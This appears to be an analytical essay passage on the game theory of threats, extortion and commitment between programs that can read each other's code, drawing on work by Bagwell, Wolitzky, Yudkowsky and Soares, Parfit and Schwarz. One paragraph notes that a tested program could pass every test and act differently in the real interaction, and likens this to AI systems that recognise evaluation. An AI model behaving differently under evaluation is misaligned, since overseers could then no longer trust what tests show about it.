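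To see why, suppose the threatener submits either Punisher or Peaceful, and Punisher costs it 0.1 more, perhaps for hardware that makes the rule binding. If the target always read the program correctly before answering, the threatener would submit Punisher, collect 4 and keep 3.9. Now suppose the target misreads the program 1% of the time but is certain that the threatener will submit Punisher. If it reads Peaceful, it concludes that it has misread and pays anyway. But then the threatener can save 0.1 by submitting Peaceful and still get paid, so the target had no reason to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where the threatener submits Peaceful and the target refuses whatever it reads.

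The extra cost matters because a successful threat never has to be carried out. If Punisher cost no more than Peaceful, the threatener would have no reason to switch to Peaceful, and extortion would remain an equilibrium. That equilibrium would be weak, because any chance of the target refusing by accident would make Peaceful the better choice.

In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. When the noise is small, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. The example above has one too, in which the threatener submits Punisher 99% of the time. The target pays whenever it reads Punisher and about 97% of the time when it reads Peaceful. A reading of Peaceful is as likely to come from a misread Punisher as from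 a real Peaceful program, so the risk of harm is one half. That is the critical risk for a demand of 4, so the target is indifferent between paying and refusing. On average the threatener still gets about 3.9 and the target −4, as with perfect reading. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found something similar for games with more players. Unless payoffs happen to tie, a game with small noise has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

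Bagwell and his critics therefore predict different behavior. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested both predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin. The first player in each pair could commit to the large output of a market leader, and the second player then saw a signal of that choice. Pairs changed after each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first players committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's equilibrium looked plausible only while players were new to the noisier game. Even without noise, one second player punished first players who committed, from the second round to the end, although this lowered both players' payoffs.

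A small cost of reading can have the same effect as noise. If the target is sure it will find Punisher, it won't spend anything to check, and the threatener can again save money by submitting Peaceful. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows this for many standard games, but also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second player chooses how precise a signal to buy, and a randomized equilibrium preserves the whole value of commitment. So a target should not expect much protection from a small chance of misreading.

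### Changes that the other player cannot detect

A reader may instead be unable to detect exactly the differences that matter. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief in place of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief is always certain and correct, the game is the program game of the earlier sections. If every program produces the same belief, reading reveals nothing, and each player is in effect choosing an action in the ordinary game.

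Between these extremes, a player may be able to change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always do this. For any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, the player can get any action it wants by substituting a program that produces the same belief in the opponent.

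If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose that in a pure program equilibrium, one player's action is not its best reply to the other's. That player could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a better action. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. Conversely, if two actions form an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so do two programs that always take those actions.

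The threat game has only one pure equilibrium, in which the target refuses and the threatener does nothing, so extortion is no longer a pure equilibrium. At (4, −4), the target can replace Payer with a program that looks the same to the threatener but refuses. The threatener's program still does no harm, so the target gets 0 instead of −4.

Only the target needs to be able to read the other agent's code. If only the threatener can, extortion can still be an equilibrium, because leaving a paying target alone is already the threatener's best action. But the threatener could then do equally well with a program that looks like Punisher but never does harm, so the target would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

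The theorem applies when programs choose at the same time and learn about each other only by reading each other's code. A threatener that can wait to see whether the money arrives doesn't need to read the target's code, and the target cannot disguise a refusal. The outcome then depends on how well the target reads the threatener's code.

Duclaux and colleagues give testing as a practical example of undetectable deviations. If a player can only run the other's program on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs. A target could pay in every test and refuse the real demand. Testing prevents this only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction. The paper compares this to the problem of AI systems that recognize when someone is evaluating them.

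### How much transparency cooperation needs

FairBot is no longer safe from defectors when it has only a belief about which program its opponent is running. The version for partial reading looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate for each program in its belief, and cooperates if the programs with proofs have enough total probability. Each proof is correct, but the real opponent may not be one of those programs.

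Duclaux and colleagues use "caution" to mean how much probability counts as enough, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested different levels of caution with eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. They also varied transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Some signals depended on how similarly programs behave, and others on how similar their code is. For each combination, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common.

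Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation when the signals described behavior, and 0.07 when they described code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the threshold, nearly all populations settled on defection, although some kept cycling in a few narrow ranges.

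These figures assume a particular answer to the open question about proof length. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold above which it occurs. We can also infer little about other agents from the exact numbers, because they come from only eight programs. The more useful result is that a fairly vague signal can support cooperation if the programs act on it.

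The experiments did not include a threat game, where a threatener can respond to poor reading by asking for less. Suppose the target reads Punisher correctly, but the threatener's program has only a probability *a* of reading the target correctly. It does harm whenever it reads "refuse". A target that refuses is then harmed with probability *a*, and one that pays *x* is harmed with probability 1 − a. Paying is better as long as

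x < 8(2a − 1).

| Accuracy of the threatener's reading | Upper limit on the demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the threatener does no better than chance and can extract nothing. Above 0.5, it can still extract something, though less when its accuracy is lower. Reading errors also create a new loss, because the threatener sometimes harms a target that has met its demand.

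### Demands that the target cannot read clearly

A target may know that the threatener will punish refusal but be unsure how much the threatener's program will take. Wolitzky (2022) studies this kind of uncertainty in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*. A claimant takes a share *x* of a resource worth 1, and a responder sees a noisy signal of the claim before accepting it or starting a conflict. The responder gets 1 − *x* if it accepts, and both get 0 if there is a conflict. His examples include a state that builds on disputed islands and a factory whose regulator can't tell exactly how much it pollutes.

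Every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict, even though both players know each other's preferences and the resource is perfectly divisible. If the responder accepted after every signal, the claimant could take more than the whole resource without being caught. The responder must therefore reject some claims that look high. It is willing to do so only if it expects to get nothing by accepting, so in any equilibrium with a chance of agreement, the claimant takes exactly 1. The claimant could avoid conflict by asking for slightly less if it could show this clearly. Since it can't, asking for less would reduce the risk of conflict too little to justify the amount it would give up. Saying that the claim is low doesn't help, because a greedy claimant would say the same.

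In the equilibrium with the least conflict, the responder accepts whenever the signal is below a cutoff. The cutoff must make x = 1 the claimant's best choice, so that the gain from claiming slightly more exactly offsets the greater chance of rejection. If the errors are normally distributed, Wolitzky's formula gives a conflict risk of about 0.3% when their standard deviation is 0.01, 4.5% when it is 0.1, and 30% when it is 0.5.

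The threat game fits this model if the threatener can choose the size of its demand and has committed to carrying out the harm if the target refuses. Avoiding the harm saves the two players 9 in total, so a standard deviation of 0.1 in Wolitzky's model corresponds to 0.9 units of payoff. The threatener demands 8. The target is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and refuses 4.5% of the time. Vague code does not get the target better terms here, and both players now lose when the harm occurs.

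If the players meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on whether the claimant also sees the signal. If both see it, it may serve as a trip wire, because both know when the claimant has crossed it and the responder must fight. This can keep the claimant from taking the whole resource. If only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make conflict rare. But if a single rejection starts a permanent conflict, the players will almost certainly end up in one eventually.

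### Revealing facts only to those who will not exploit them

An agent that can read all of a program's rules may still not know the facts that the program can use, such as how badly a given harm would hurt its owner. Revealing those facts could prevent a fight, but it could also help the other side win one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries in a territorial dispute. The first offers a division of the territory, and the second accepts it or goes to war. Only the second knows whether its army is strong. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject, so there is war if the army is strong after all.

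Inspectors could establish whether the second country is strong, but they would also discover its weak point. The first country knows that the weak point is in one of two places, but it won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If inspectors reveal the location, it will attack. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though showing its strength would have won it a better offer.

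This silence would break down in many simpler games, but the weak point prevents that here. In those simpler games, players with good news reveal it, those with slightly worse news then do the same to avoid suspicion, and eventually everyone discloses. Economists call this unraveling.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional on the other player's commitment. The second country submits a device that reads the first country's device and admits the inspectors only if the first country's device makes the agreed offer and does not exploit the weak point. Otherwise, the second country's device reveals nothing and carries out the agreed punishment.

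Their folk theorem identifies the payoffs such devices can support. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the players must be able to produce the payoffs, here with shared random numbers if necessary, and each must expect at least its minmax payoff, given its own private facts. When the others punish a player by holding it to that minmax payoff, they share information with each other but not with that player, and the punishment must work without knowledge of its private facts. Disclosure must be verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't lie. In an earlier theorem by Forges, players could not prove their private facts, so equilibria had to give them no reason to lie. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction and makes some new efficient outcomes possible.

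Revealing private information conditionally can help in the threat game too. Suppose half of all targets would lose 8 if harmed and the other half only 2, and a committed threatener can't tell which is which. Asking for just under 8 earns it about 3.5 on average, while asking for just under 2 earns about 2. It therefore makes the larger demand and harms every target that would lose only 2. Such a target could prove that it has only 2 to lose, but it would gain nothing if the threatener then asked for 2. It does better to reveal this only to a program that will ask for 1. The threatener then gains 1 instead of losing 1 by carrying out the threat, and the target loses 1 instead of 2.

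This improves the terms of extortion but doesn't end it. The devices in the theorem's proof are also as fragile as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton construct programs that extend Oesterheld's simulation method. These programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent can gain at most a small amount by deviating.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Reading a player's code is useful only if the player then runs that code. A threatener could publish Punisher and run Peaceful, and a target could publish Refuser and run Payer. If both players can switch programs after the reading, both have undetectable deviations, and by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues they are back in the ordinary game.

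*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) suggests that trusted hardware and cryptography may help with commitment problems. For example, a tamper-resistant chip could sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which the other player could compare with the published code. The signature would not show that the owner is unable to intervene. Once the target has refused, a threatener's owner is better off by 1 if they switch the machine off before it does any harm, so the commitment is firm only to the extent that the owner can't do this.

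*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that revealing source code may be impractical, and offers an alternative. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if all agree. Otherwise each agent chooses freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any agent reading another's strategy. It also gives a threatener little leverage, because a target can decline any plan in which it meets the demand, and the threatener then has no binding commitment to do harm.

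### Refusing to read or to be read

In a version of Wolitzky's game where the players take turns making claims, a player does better when its own demands are clear to the opponent and the opponent's demands are less clear to it. He gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, which sends out clear contracts and pays little attention to counteroffers. A target that never reads demands has a similar advantage, but only if the threatener knows that before committing to the threat. Schelling gave the same warning about people who are out of reach.

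Hiding its code may not protect a target that wants to refuse a threat, even if the threatener can learn of a refusal only by reading. The refusal itself would go undetected, but the threatener can see that the code is hidden and may submit a program that harms every target it can't read. The target then loses 8, just as it would if it refused openly.

If the threatener can watch for payment instead, hiding the target's code affects only whether it makes a threat. Refuser benefits if the threatener reads its code before deciding, because a threatener that recognizes Refuser will choose Peaceful. Payer benefits from being mistaken for Refuser. When the threatener can't tell them apart, it may threaten both even if most hidden targets would refuse, because it gains 4 if the target is Payer and loses only 1 if it is Refuser. Refusers therefore have a reason to publish their code, and once they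 do, the threatener can infer that the targets still hiding theirs are Payers.

Payer stays hidden only if something stops Refusers from publishing their code. Some Refusers may be unable to prove what code they run. Others may have a vulnerability in the same code and want to show it only to programs that commit to not exploiting it.

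## Refusing threats as a fixed policy

Refuser does well if the threatener reads its code before deciding whether to threaten. But suppose the threatener has submitted Punisher anyway and the demand has arrived. Giving in is now better than being harmed, so an agent that decides afresh has good reason to give in. A threatener that can read that agent's code will know this in advance. Whether an agent should refuse even after the demand arrives depends on whether it ought to choose the best act available now or the best policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation it may meet.

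### What three decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, given what has already happened. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Anyone who predicts the agent accurately is in effect computing the same function, like a second calculator working out the same sum. The agent therefore assumes that if it chose differently, the prediction would differ too.

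Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, shows how the theories differ. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has prepared two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in them, and it usually gets $1,000. Evidential and functional agents take only the opaque box and usually get $1,000,000.

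Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theories to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct. The target then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

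The causal agent pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The evidential agent also pays, because once it has the letter, learning that it had paid would be better news than learning that it had refused. The blackmailer foresees this and sends letters to both. Yet both agents would have spent money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

The functional agent compares the two possible outputs of its decision function. If the function returns "pay" when a letter arrives, the blackmailer predicts this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she predicts that and sends nothing, so refusing is better. The agent would reason this way even while holding the letter, which many people find strange. It doesn't take the letter's arrival as given, because the blackmailer's decision to send it depended on a prediction of the choice the agent is now making.

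In the threat game, a threatener that reads the target's code perfectly before choosing its own program will submit Punisher if the target follows causal or evidential decision theory, and the target gets −4. If the target follows functional decision theory, the threatener will submit Peaceful, and the target gets 0. Other policy-level theories, such as updateless decision theory, also recommend refusing the threat in this game.

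Evidential agents have a further weakness, shown by a case called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Given that she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying does nothing to the house. A causal agent pays only when the harm depends on payment, and here the sender is not threatening any harm, only selling good news.

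### How accurate the threatener must be

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, while a payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. The functional agent therefore refuses, even when a mistaken letter has arrived and refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. (The paper's example of such a rate is 0.011%, which must be a misprint for 0.11%, since 0.011% of $1,000,000 is only $110.)

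For the threat game, suppose the threatener threatens only targets that it predicts will pay, and always carries out its threat after a refusal. Its prediction is right with probability r, whichever kind of target it faces. A refuser then receives a threat with probability 1 − r and loses 8(1 − r) on average. A payer receives one with probability r and loses 4r. Refusing is better if

8(1 − r) < 4r, which means r > 2/3.

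For a demand D backed by a harm H, the condition becomes

r > H / (H + D).

| Demand, with a harm of 8 | Refusing is better if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.53 |

The threatener may be better at recognizing one kind of target than the other. If payers receive threats with probability a and refusers with probability b, refusing is better when b/a < D/H. In the threat game, refusing is therefore better only if refusers are threatened less than half as often as payers, and in mechanical blackmail only if they are threatened less than a thousandth as often.

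A threatener can adapt by asking for less. With a harm of 8, a target that chooses the best policy will give in to any demand below 8(1 − r)/r. That limit is 0.89 when r is 0.9, and only 0.08 when r is 0.99. In the previous section, better reading let an already committed threatener demand more. Here, better reading protects refusers because the threatener reads the target's code before deciding whether to make the threat.

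An accuracy above 2/3 is not enough to protect a refuser who lives among many payers, because the threatener may still gain on average by threatening targets it classifies as refusers. It gains 4 from a payer and loses 1 on a refuser, so a threat is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above one fifth. If half of all targets are payers and the threatener's accuracy is 0.75, a quarter of the targets it classifies as refusers are really payers, so it does better to threaten everyone in that group too. It has no reason to spare them until its accuracy exceeds 0.8, or 0.97 if nine tenths of targets are payers.

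### Threateners that ignore the target's policy

Refusing helps only by making threats less likely. Against a program that threatens everyone, a target that refuses loses 8 and one that pays loses 4, no matter how well the program can read the target's code. The target should therefore pay under both a policy-level theory and causal decision theory. Similarly, a driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because a policy of not swerving wouldn't make boulders less likely to fall.

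If the target can't tell which kind of threatener it faces, its best policy depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a fraction m of threateners threaten everyone, while the rest perfectly predict the target's response and threaten only payers. A refuser loses 8m on average and a payer loses 4, so refusing is better when m is below one half.

A target that can read code could try to give in to the fixed programs and refuse the others. But threateners would then have a reason to delete the part of their code that predicts the target. Whether a threatener can gain by doing this is disputed.

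Defenders of refusal say that deleting the prediction is itself a choice. If an author made her program act like a boulder because she expected targets to yield, the program exists because of the targets' policy, and they should refuse it as they would refuse her. They should yield only if the threat has some other origin, as with a real boulder or the mortgage lender's letter. If targets are known to follow this rule, an author gains nothing by deleting the prediction.

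Critics answer that whoever writes the threatening program can use the same reasoning. She can build the fixed program without first considering whether targets will refuse, and leave them to adapt. Any reason a target has for ignoring how the threatener was built is also a reason for the threatener to ignore how the target was built. The argument for refusal doesn't show why the target's policy should be the one that stays fixed. If that depends on who commits first, both sides have a reason to commit quickly.

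In the threat game, a program that threatens everyone is profitable only if more than one fifth of targets pay, so nobody would gain by building one if all targets refused. But a single target can't bring this about. If half of all targets are causal agents that pay, the program earns 1.5 per target even if all the others refuse. Each refuser then loses 8 instead of 4 without deterring anyone from building the program.

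Policy-level reasoning can help if many targets reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they know they are all functional agents, each realizes the others will reach the same conclusion, so they all vote. Targets can reason the same way about refusing threats. If more than four fifths of all targets reason alike, their refusal makes the fixed program unprofitable even if everyone else pays. If fewer do, they can't stop an author who is counting on the others to pay, and they do better to pay too.

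As with the reputation test in the first section, the target would still have to judge why the program exists. If it wrongly concludes that the author was counting on payment, it refuses and loses 8 to a program that would have threatened it anyway. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pays for a threat that its own policy encouraged. Yudkowsky and Soares's case avoids this problem by stipulating that the blackmailer predicts the target and acts on the prediction.

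### The older debate about transparent agents

Philosophers were already debating this problem in the 1980s, in terms of people who cannot hide their dispositions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a robber who threatens to start shooting a man's children unless the man opens the safe that holds his gold. Refusing is dangerous, but so is complying, because the robber may kill the family anyway to stop them from reporting his car to the police. The man remembers reading Schelling and takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational, and calls this "rational irrationality".

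Parfit also imagines transparent people, who can't deceive each other. Someone who always carries out threats could enslave the others, who could protect themselves by becoming people who always ignore threats. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit tests this disposition with two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and has tried to enslave the other with threats, but the other has escaped by becoming a threat-ignorer. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. Parfit holds that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational to keep the coconut and die.

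Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would be more advantageous. Transparent people who keep their promises can enter agreements that others would exclude them from if they didn't. Gauthier therefore thought it rational to be disposed to keep promises, and he counted an act as rational if it came from a rational disposition. Parfit reports that Gauthier at first accepted that this made it rational to die for the coconut, but later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made its life go better.

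Parfit replied with a version of the story in which being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life and rescuers have just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, it would still be rational for the man to ignore the threat and die. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be useful now, but then it would also be rational to break any promise when one could gain by doing so secretly, which would defeat the purpose of his theory.

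The coconut is less of a problem for a policy-level theory, which also considers how often the bomber threatens refusers by mistake. If the man values his life as much as a million coconuts, refusing to hand one over is better only if people who refuse get such threats less than a millionth as often as people who give in. Bombers surely make mistakes more often than that, so he could refuse slavery and still give up a coconut. Parfit notes that Gauthier suggested any such exception might make the disposition less valuable. Gauthier had a point, because a man who gives up one coconut may get many more demands, and he then has to count everything he expects to lose.

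When a threat fails, the threatener faces the same question of whether it is rational to carry out a threat that it was rational to make. Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, argued in 1978 that it could be right to intend to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would be wrong. In his toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mild toxin the following afternoon. He pays in the morning, so the winner then has no reason to drink. Kavka argued that people who see this in advance can't form the intention at all. A threatener that always picks the best act of the moment has the same difficulty, because targets can read in its code that it would leave them alone if they refused.

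Gauthier held that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational, so is retaliating when deterrence fails. David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Gauthier answered that one can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit sided with Lewis, arguing that the policy succeeds through the intention and that any harmful acts are only side effects. Between agents that can read each other's code, however, the intention deters only if the program would in fact retaliate.

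By the time of *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier no longer defended carrying out failed threats, though he still defended keeping promises. Keeping a costly promise can still leave someone better off than if there had been no agreement, whereas carrying out a failed threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. A transparent threatener that accepted Gauthier's later view could not credibly make such a threat, but a target can't rely on every threatener accepting that view.

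### Is refusing rational, or only a good commitment?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published a critical review of it, *On Functional Decision Theory*, in 2018. He imagines a victim who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts behavior extremely reliably but not perfectly, and the victim knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, which Schwarz calls insane. He argues that once the threat has arrived, it doesn't matter that someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

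Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better than causal agents. Among agents that have already received a threat, causal agents do better because they pay. Functional agents may do better on average across all agents, because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz agrees that comparing these averages is useful to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he points out that the result depends on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes agents for using functional decision theory.

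Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this point. No decision theory can protect an agent from someone who punishes it for using that theory, so they compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. They concede that they have no precise definition of fairness, and Schwarz sees no independent reason to judge theories by this standard. Readable code makes unfair problems easier to create, because a threatener can see how the target decides as well as what it will do. The threatener could harm every functional agent, but it would lose 1 each time and would gain only if others changed their code in response.

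One reader replied on Schwarz's blog that if prediction is perfect, a functional agent never receives the threat, so it is never in the situation where it does worse. Schwarz answered that his cases involve predictors who can make mistakes. He accepted that selfish functional agents often do better on average, but he doesn't think this shows which act is rational. He would compare how well the theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

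Another reply was that the person who seems to face the blackmailer may only be the blackmailer's model of the target. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real. But a program that reads code may predict a target by running it, and the target may then be unable to tell the simulation from the real demand. A simulated target's choice affects what the threatener does next. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores this idea, building on a result by Piccione and Rubinstein. When prediction works by simulation, a causal agent can follow the policy that is best when chosen in advance if it weights each possibility by how many times it would face the choice in that possibility.

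In the threat game, suppose the threatener simulates the target once and makes a real demand only if the simulated target pays. The simulated target cares about what happens to the real target. If it expects to refuse whenever it sees a demand, it can infer that any demand it sees is simulated, because the threatener would never make a real one. Refusing in the simulation then prevents the real threat, so even a causal agent refuses.

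A target that expects to pay would see the demand twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, and would give each a probability of one half. Refusing leads to 0 if the demand is simulated and −8 if it is real, an average of −4. Paying also gives −4, so the target is indifferent, and it would do better to pay if the demand were below 4. A causal agent can therefore be stable either as a refuser or as a payer. The argument also doesn't apply directly to a threatener that searches for a proof or compares texts, because such a threatener never runs a copy of the target. One question in the 2024 paper is whether every problem of this kind can be replaced with an equivalent that uses simulations.

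Schwarz also raises a more technical objection, that a functional agent must imagine something mathematically impossible: its decision function giving an output that it does not in fact give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it is unclear what the agent should conclude. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of such reasoning. The problem arises when an agent reasons this way about its own finished code. It doesn't arise for a designer choosing between Payer and Refuser, because these are different programs and the designer can ask what the threatener would do against each.

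This is one reason to see policy-level theories as theories about which commitments are good, not which acts are rational. On this view, an agent could commit now to doing, in every later situation, whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. It would then refuse blackmail without having to believe that refusing is rational once the threat has been made. Parfit takes a similar view of the threat-ignorer.

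Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one were bound. Binding takes foresight and can use up resources, while an agent that follows functional decision theory needs no preparation. They add that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents should hide from their children because it would make the children worse off. Parfit had already rejected this kind of argument when arguing against Gauthier. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

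A designer who holds either view can write the same refusing program. The disagreement matters if the agent can still change its code after a demand arrives. An agent that refuses only because of an earlier commitment, and now thinks refusal is irrational, has a reason to remove the commitment. A threatener that sees this in the agent's code can expect it to give in. A functional agent has no reason to change its code, because it still judges refusal to be the best output. The two agents may also differ if the threatener read the target's code before the target made its commitment. A causal agent gains nothing by binding itself to refuse this threatener, since it can no longer influence the threatener's prediction.

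Schwarz suggests building a causal agent with enough pride that it would rather suffer the harm than pay a blackmailer. In the threat game, its dislike of paying must be worth more than 4, like the forfeit in the first section. It then wants to refuse even after the threat has arrived, so it has no reason to change its code. But smaller demands require more pride. If the threatener asks for only 1, the dislike must be worth more than 7. This pride also makes the agent refuse a program that threatens everyone, so it loses 8 when it could have paid 4. To avoid that loss, its pride would have to depend on why someone built the program, and the agent would again have to judge the author's motives.

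## Refusing with a chosen probability

In the last section, each target either always paid or always refused, and threatening a mixed group of them was profitable only if more than one in five paid. A single target can produce the same odds by randomizing. If it refuses with probability q, and the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal, the threatener expects

4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q.

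This is negative when q is above 4/5. If the target refuses 81% of the time, the threatener loses an average of 0.05 per threat. A threatener that reads the target's code before choosing its own program will therefore submit Peaceful, as it would against Refuser.

More generally, if carrying out the threat costs the threatener c, a demand of D is unprofitable when

q > D / (D + c).

| Demand | Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | Refusal probability must exceed |
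|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

As the threatener's cost falls to zero, the required probability of refusal approaches 1, because a threatener that risks nothing profits from even a small chance of payment. The formula does not include the harm to the target. The threatener's cost matters a great deal to a target choosing a policy in advance, although it made no difference to a target facing a finished Punisher program. The target also needs a refusal probability for every size of demand, or the threatener will pick a demand that the target refuses too rarely.

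### The ultimatum game

The same idea applies to bargaining over a gain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to divide a sum, here 10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if it refuses, both get nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) credits the game to a 1982 paper by Güth and colleagues.

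Once an offer above zero has been made, a responder that wants only money should accept it, so subgame perfection predicts tiny offers and no refusals. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023) point out in *Ultimatum game* that experiments have refuted this prediction. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of the Kenyan farmers in one experiment refused offers of 30%.

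A proposer dividing 10 with a responder whose code it can read will offer 1 if the responder accepts everything. If the responder refuses everything below 5, a proposer that wants money will offer 5, but one that sincerely believes 4.99 is the responder's fair share will offer that, and both will get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests a policy between these two. The responder accepts any offer it considers fair, and accepts a lower one with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. An offer of 4 leaves 6 for the proposer, so the responder accepts it with a probability just under 5/6. At 83%, the proposer expects 4.98, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an even split, and the responder expects 3.32.

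The next table compares this rule with the behavior of people in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Highest acceptance rate under the rule | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's average gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 1.80 |

Human responders also refuse low offers often enough to make the even split the proposer's best choice, but they refuse much more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept nearly anything. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer an average of 4.90, while doves accept it with probability 0.9, which gives 6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 earns more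 on average than offering 5. The other responders must then refuse more often to keep the even split the proposer's best choice. In the threat game, if a tenth of targets always pay and look like the rest, the rest must refuse with probability above 8/9.

People are also far more willing to accept an offer of 2 if they know that the proposer could not have offered more. The rule explains this, because refusing can't bring a better offer when the proposer is unable to make one. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes wouldn't explain the difference.

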